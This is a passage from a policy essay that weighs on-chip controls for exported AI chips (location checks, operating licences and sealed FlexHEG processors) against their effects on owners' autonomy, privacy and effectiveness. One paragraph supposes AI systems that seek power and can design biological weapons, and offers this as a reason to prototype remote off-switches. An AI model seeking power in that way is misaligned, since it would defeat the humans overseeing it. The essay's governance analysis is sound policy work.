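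CSET's researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the built-in signal-delay checks did. But this result comes from a model, and CSET warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that supporters have neglected. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends inspections to follow up the leads.

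A smaller share of flags would be false for AI chips than for 3D printers, because smuggled chips are much less rare than printed gun parts. Suppose BIS checks 1,000,000 exported chips, of which 50,000 are in the wrong country, and the check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 40,000 smuggled chips and 9,500 others, so about four flags in five would be right. The false flags would also tend to cluster, since all the chips in one building share a connection. An inspector might clear thousands of them in a single visit.

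No on-chip measure would cover every route to advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and that better algorithms and smaller models have already made chips less decisive. If so, the benefit of each restriction is limited to the delay or expense it adds.

### The three designs compared

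| Question | Location check | Operating licence | Sealed processor (FlexHEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it block? | Nothing by itself, since it only records. A geographic lock added later would block all work in some places. | All work once the allowance runs out. This is a capability restriction. | Work that breaks the agreed rules, such as training above a set size. |
| Autonomy | Hardly affected | Owners need repeated permission for lawful work. | Constant inspection could discourage unusual but lawful research. |
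| Ownership | The owner keeps full use but can't keep the location private. | The owner loses the right to use the chip indefinitely. | The owner can't open, repair or modify the device. |
| Lawful users | Owners near a border, offline or on slow connections may come under suspicion. | Customers lose service if the network, the provider or the keys fail. | False alarms can stop or destroy chips, and secrets may leak. |
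| Effectiveness and milder measures | It produces leads at lower cost than inspections but misses remote use. | It could make stolen chips useless, but nobody has tested it at scale. Location checks are milder. | Unknown without a prototype. Inspections and declarations by data centres are milder. |
| Control | Whoever runs the landmarks and the register of chips | Whoever holds the signing keys can stop every chip. | The parties together, if none can change the rules alone |

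### Location checks: justified if they only report

A location check is justified for data-centre chips that a company exports under US controls, provided it only reports their location. Preventing large-scale smuggling is a serious aim, the check should help, and an honest owner loses little except privacy about which country the chips are in. Relying on inspections alone costs more for the same result and brings strangers into the owner's building.

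The law should allow the landmarks to record only what they need to identify the country, and nothing about the chip's work. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run them, which would avoid relying on a chipmaker that profits from the sales it is checking. The law should also require an inspection before any penalty for a flagged chip, and it should exempt consumer graphics cards.

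The most important condition is a ban on turning the location check into a lock. *The Closing Window* proposes that new chips should work only if they can prove their location. That would move the measure several rungs up the ladder, and an honest owner whose landmark failed would lose the use of the chip as well as privacy.

A field trial could overturn this judgement if it wrongly flagged many chips in countries next to China, or if researchers copied the keys from chips cheaply. Good evidence that Chinese companies rent most of the foreign computing power they use could also overturn it, because finding smuggled chips would then achieve much less.

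### Operating licences: not yet, with one possible exception

A general requirement for operating licences would fail the test today. It would put every lawful user at risk from a failure of the network or the keys, and would give the holder of those keys more power over computing than any government now has. Nobody has demonstrated its benefit. A right-to-compute law like Montana's wouldn't protect users from a federal requirement, since it doesn't bind the federal government.

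The exception is a buyer who would otherwise get no chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable on-chip controls could let the United States keep selling chips to countries it might otherwise refuse to supply. For a company in such a country, a chip that needs regular licences may be better than none, and an informed buyer could reasonably accept the terms. The contract should state the grounds for refusing a licence and offer a refund if the provider refused one without cause. Even then, the arrangement would create a working off-switch that a later government could extend to everybody.

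Several developments would strengthen the case for a wider requirement. Engineers would need to run licensed chips for a long period and publish how often the chips wrongly stopped, and outside experts would need to attack the chips and fail. The keys would have to be divided among parties that don't answer to the same government. Hospitals and other essential services would need a reserve allowance that outlasts any plausible breakdown.

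The danger could also change. Petrie gives the example of an AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. Governments might then need to stop chips in places they couldn't find, and an inspection regime would be too slow. Because new hardware takes years to reach production, governments would benefit from having already tested a design. This is a good reason to build and attack prototypes now, but it doesn't justify selling chips with a working switch, since the buyers would bear the risk of its misuse from the first day.

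### Sealed processors: worth research, and perhaps a treaty

FlexHEG does best on control and worst on whether it works. Requiring several governments to agree on the rules protects each from the others. The rules could also be narrower than an operating licence and leave small training runs and ordinary services unrestricted. But the guarantee processor would have access to everything the chip does, and owners would have to trust that it doesn't leak their data or contain a backdoor.

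No government can justify requiring a device that nobody has built. Even if a prototype existed, a single country would struggle to justify imposing it on others, for the reasons Vipra gives. An agreement between rivals would be easier to justify, because each side would accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the other. The restriction might also be the mildest one that either side would trust, since the alternative could be foreign inspectors in its most secret data centres.

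The design would be a serious candidate for such a treaty if research showed that the sealed unit could survive attacks by well-funded state laboratories while running at full speed, that its false-alarm rate was low enough for clusters of 100,000 chips, and that each country could examine the other's units before relying on them. Private companies and their customers would also need a say in the rules, because the governments negotiating them would protect their own secrets first. If training methods improved until small, scattered groups of chips could produce dangerous models, limiting the size of a training run would protect nobody, and there would be little reason left to use the sealed processor.
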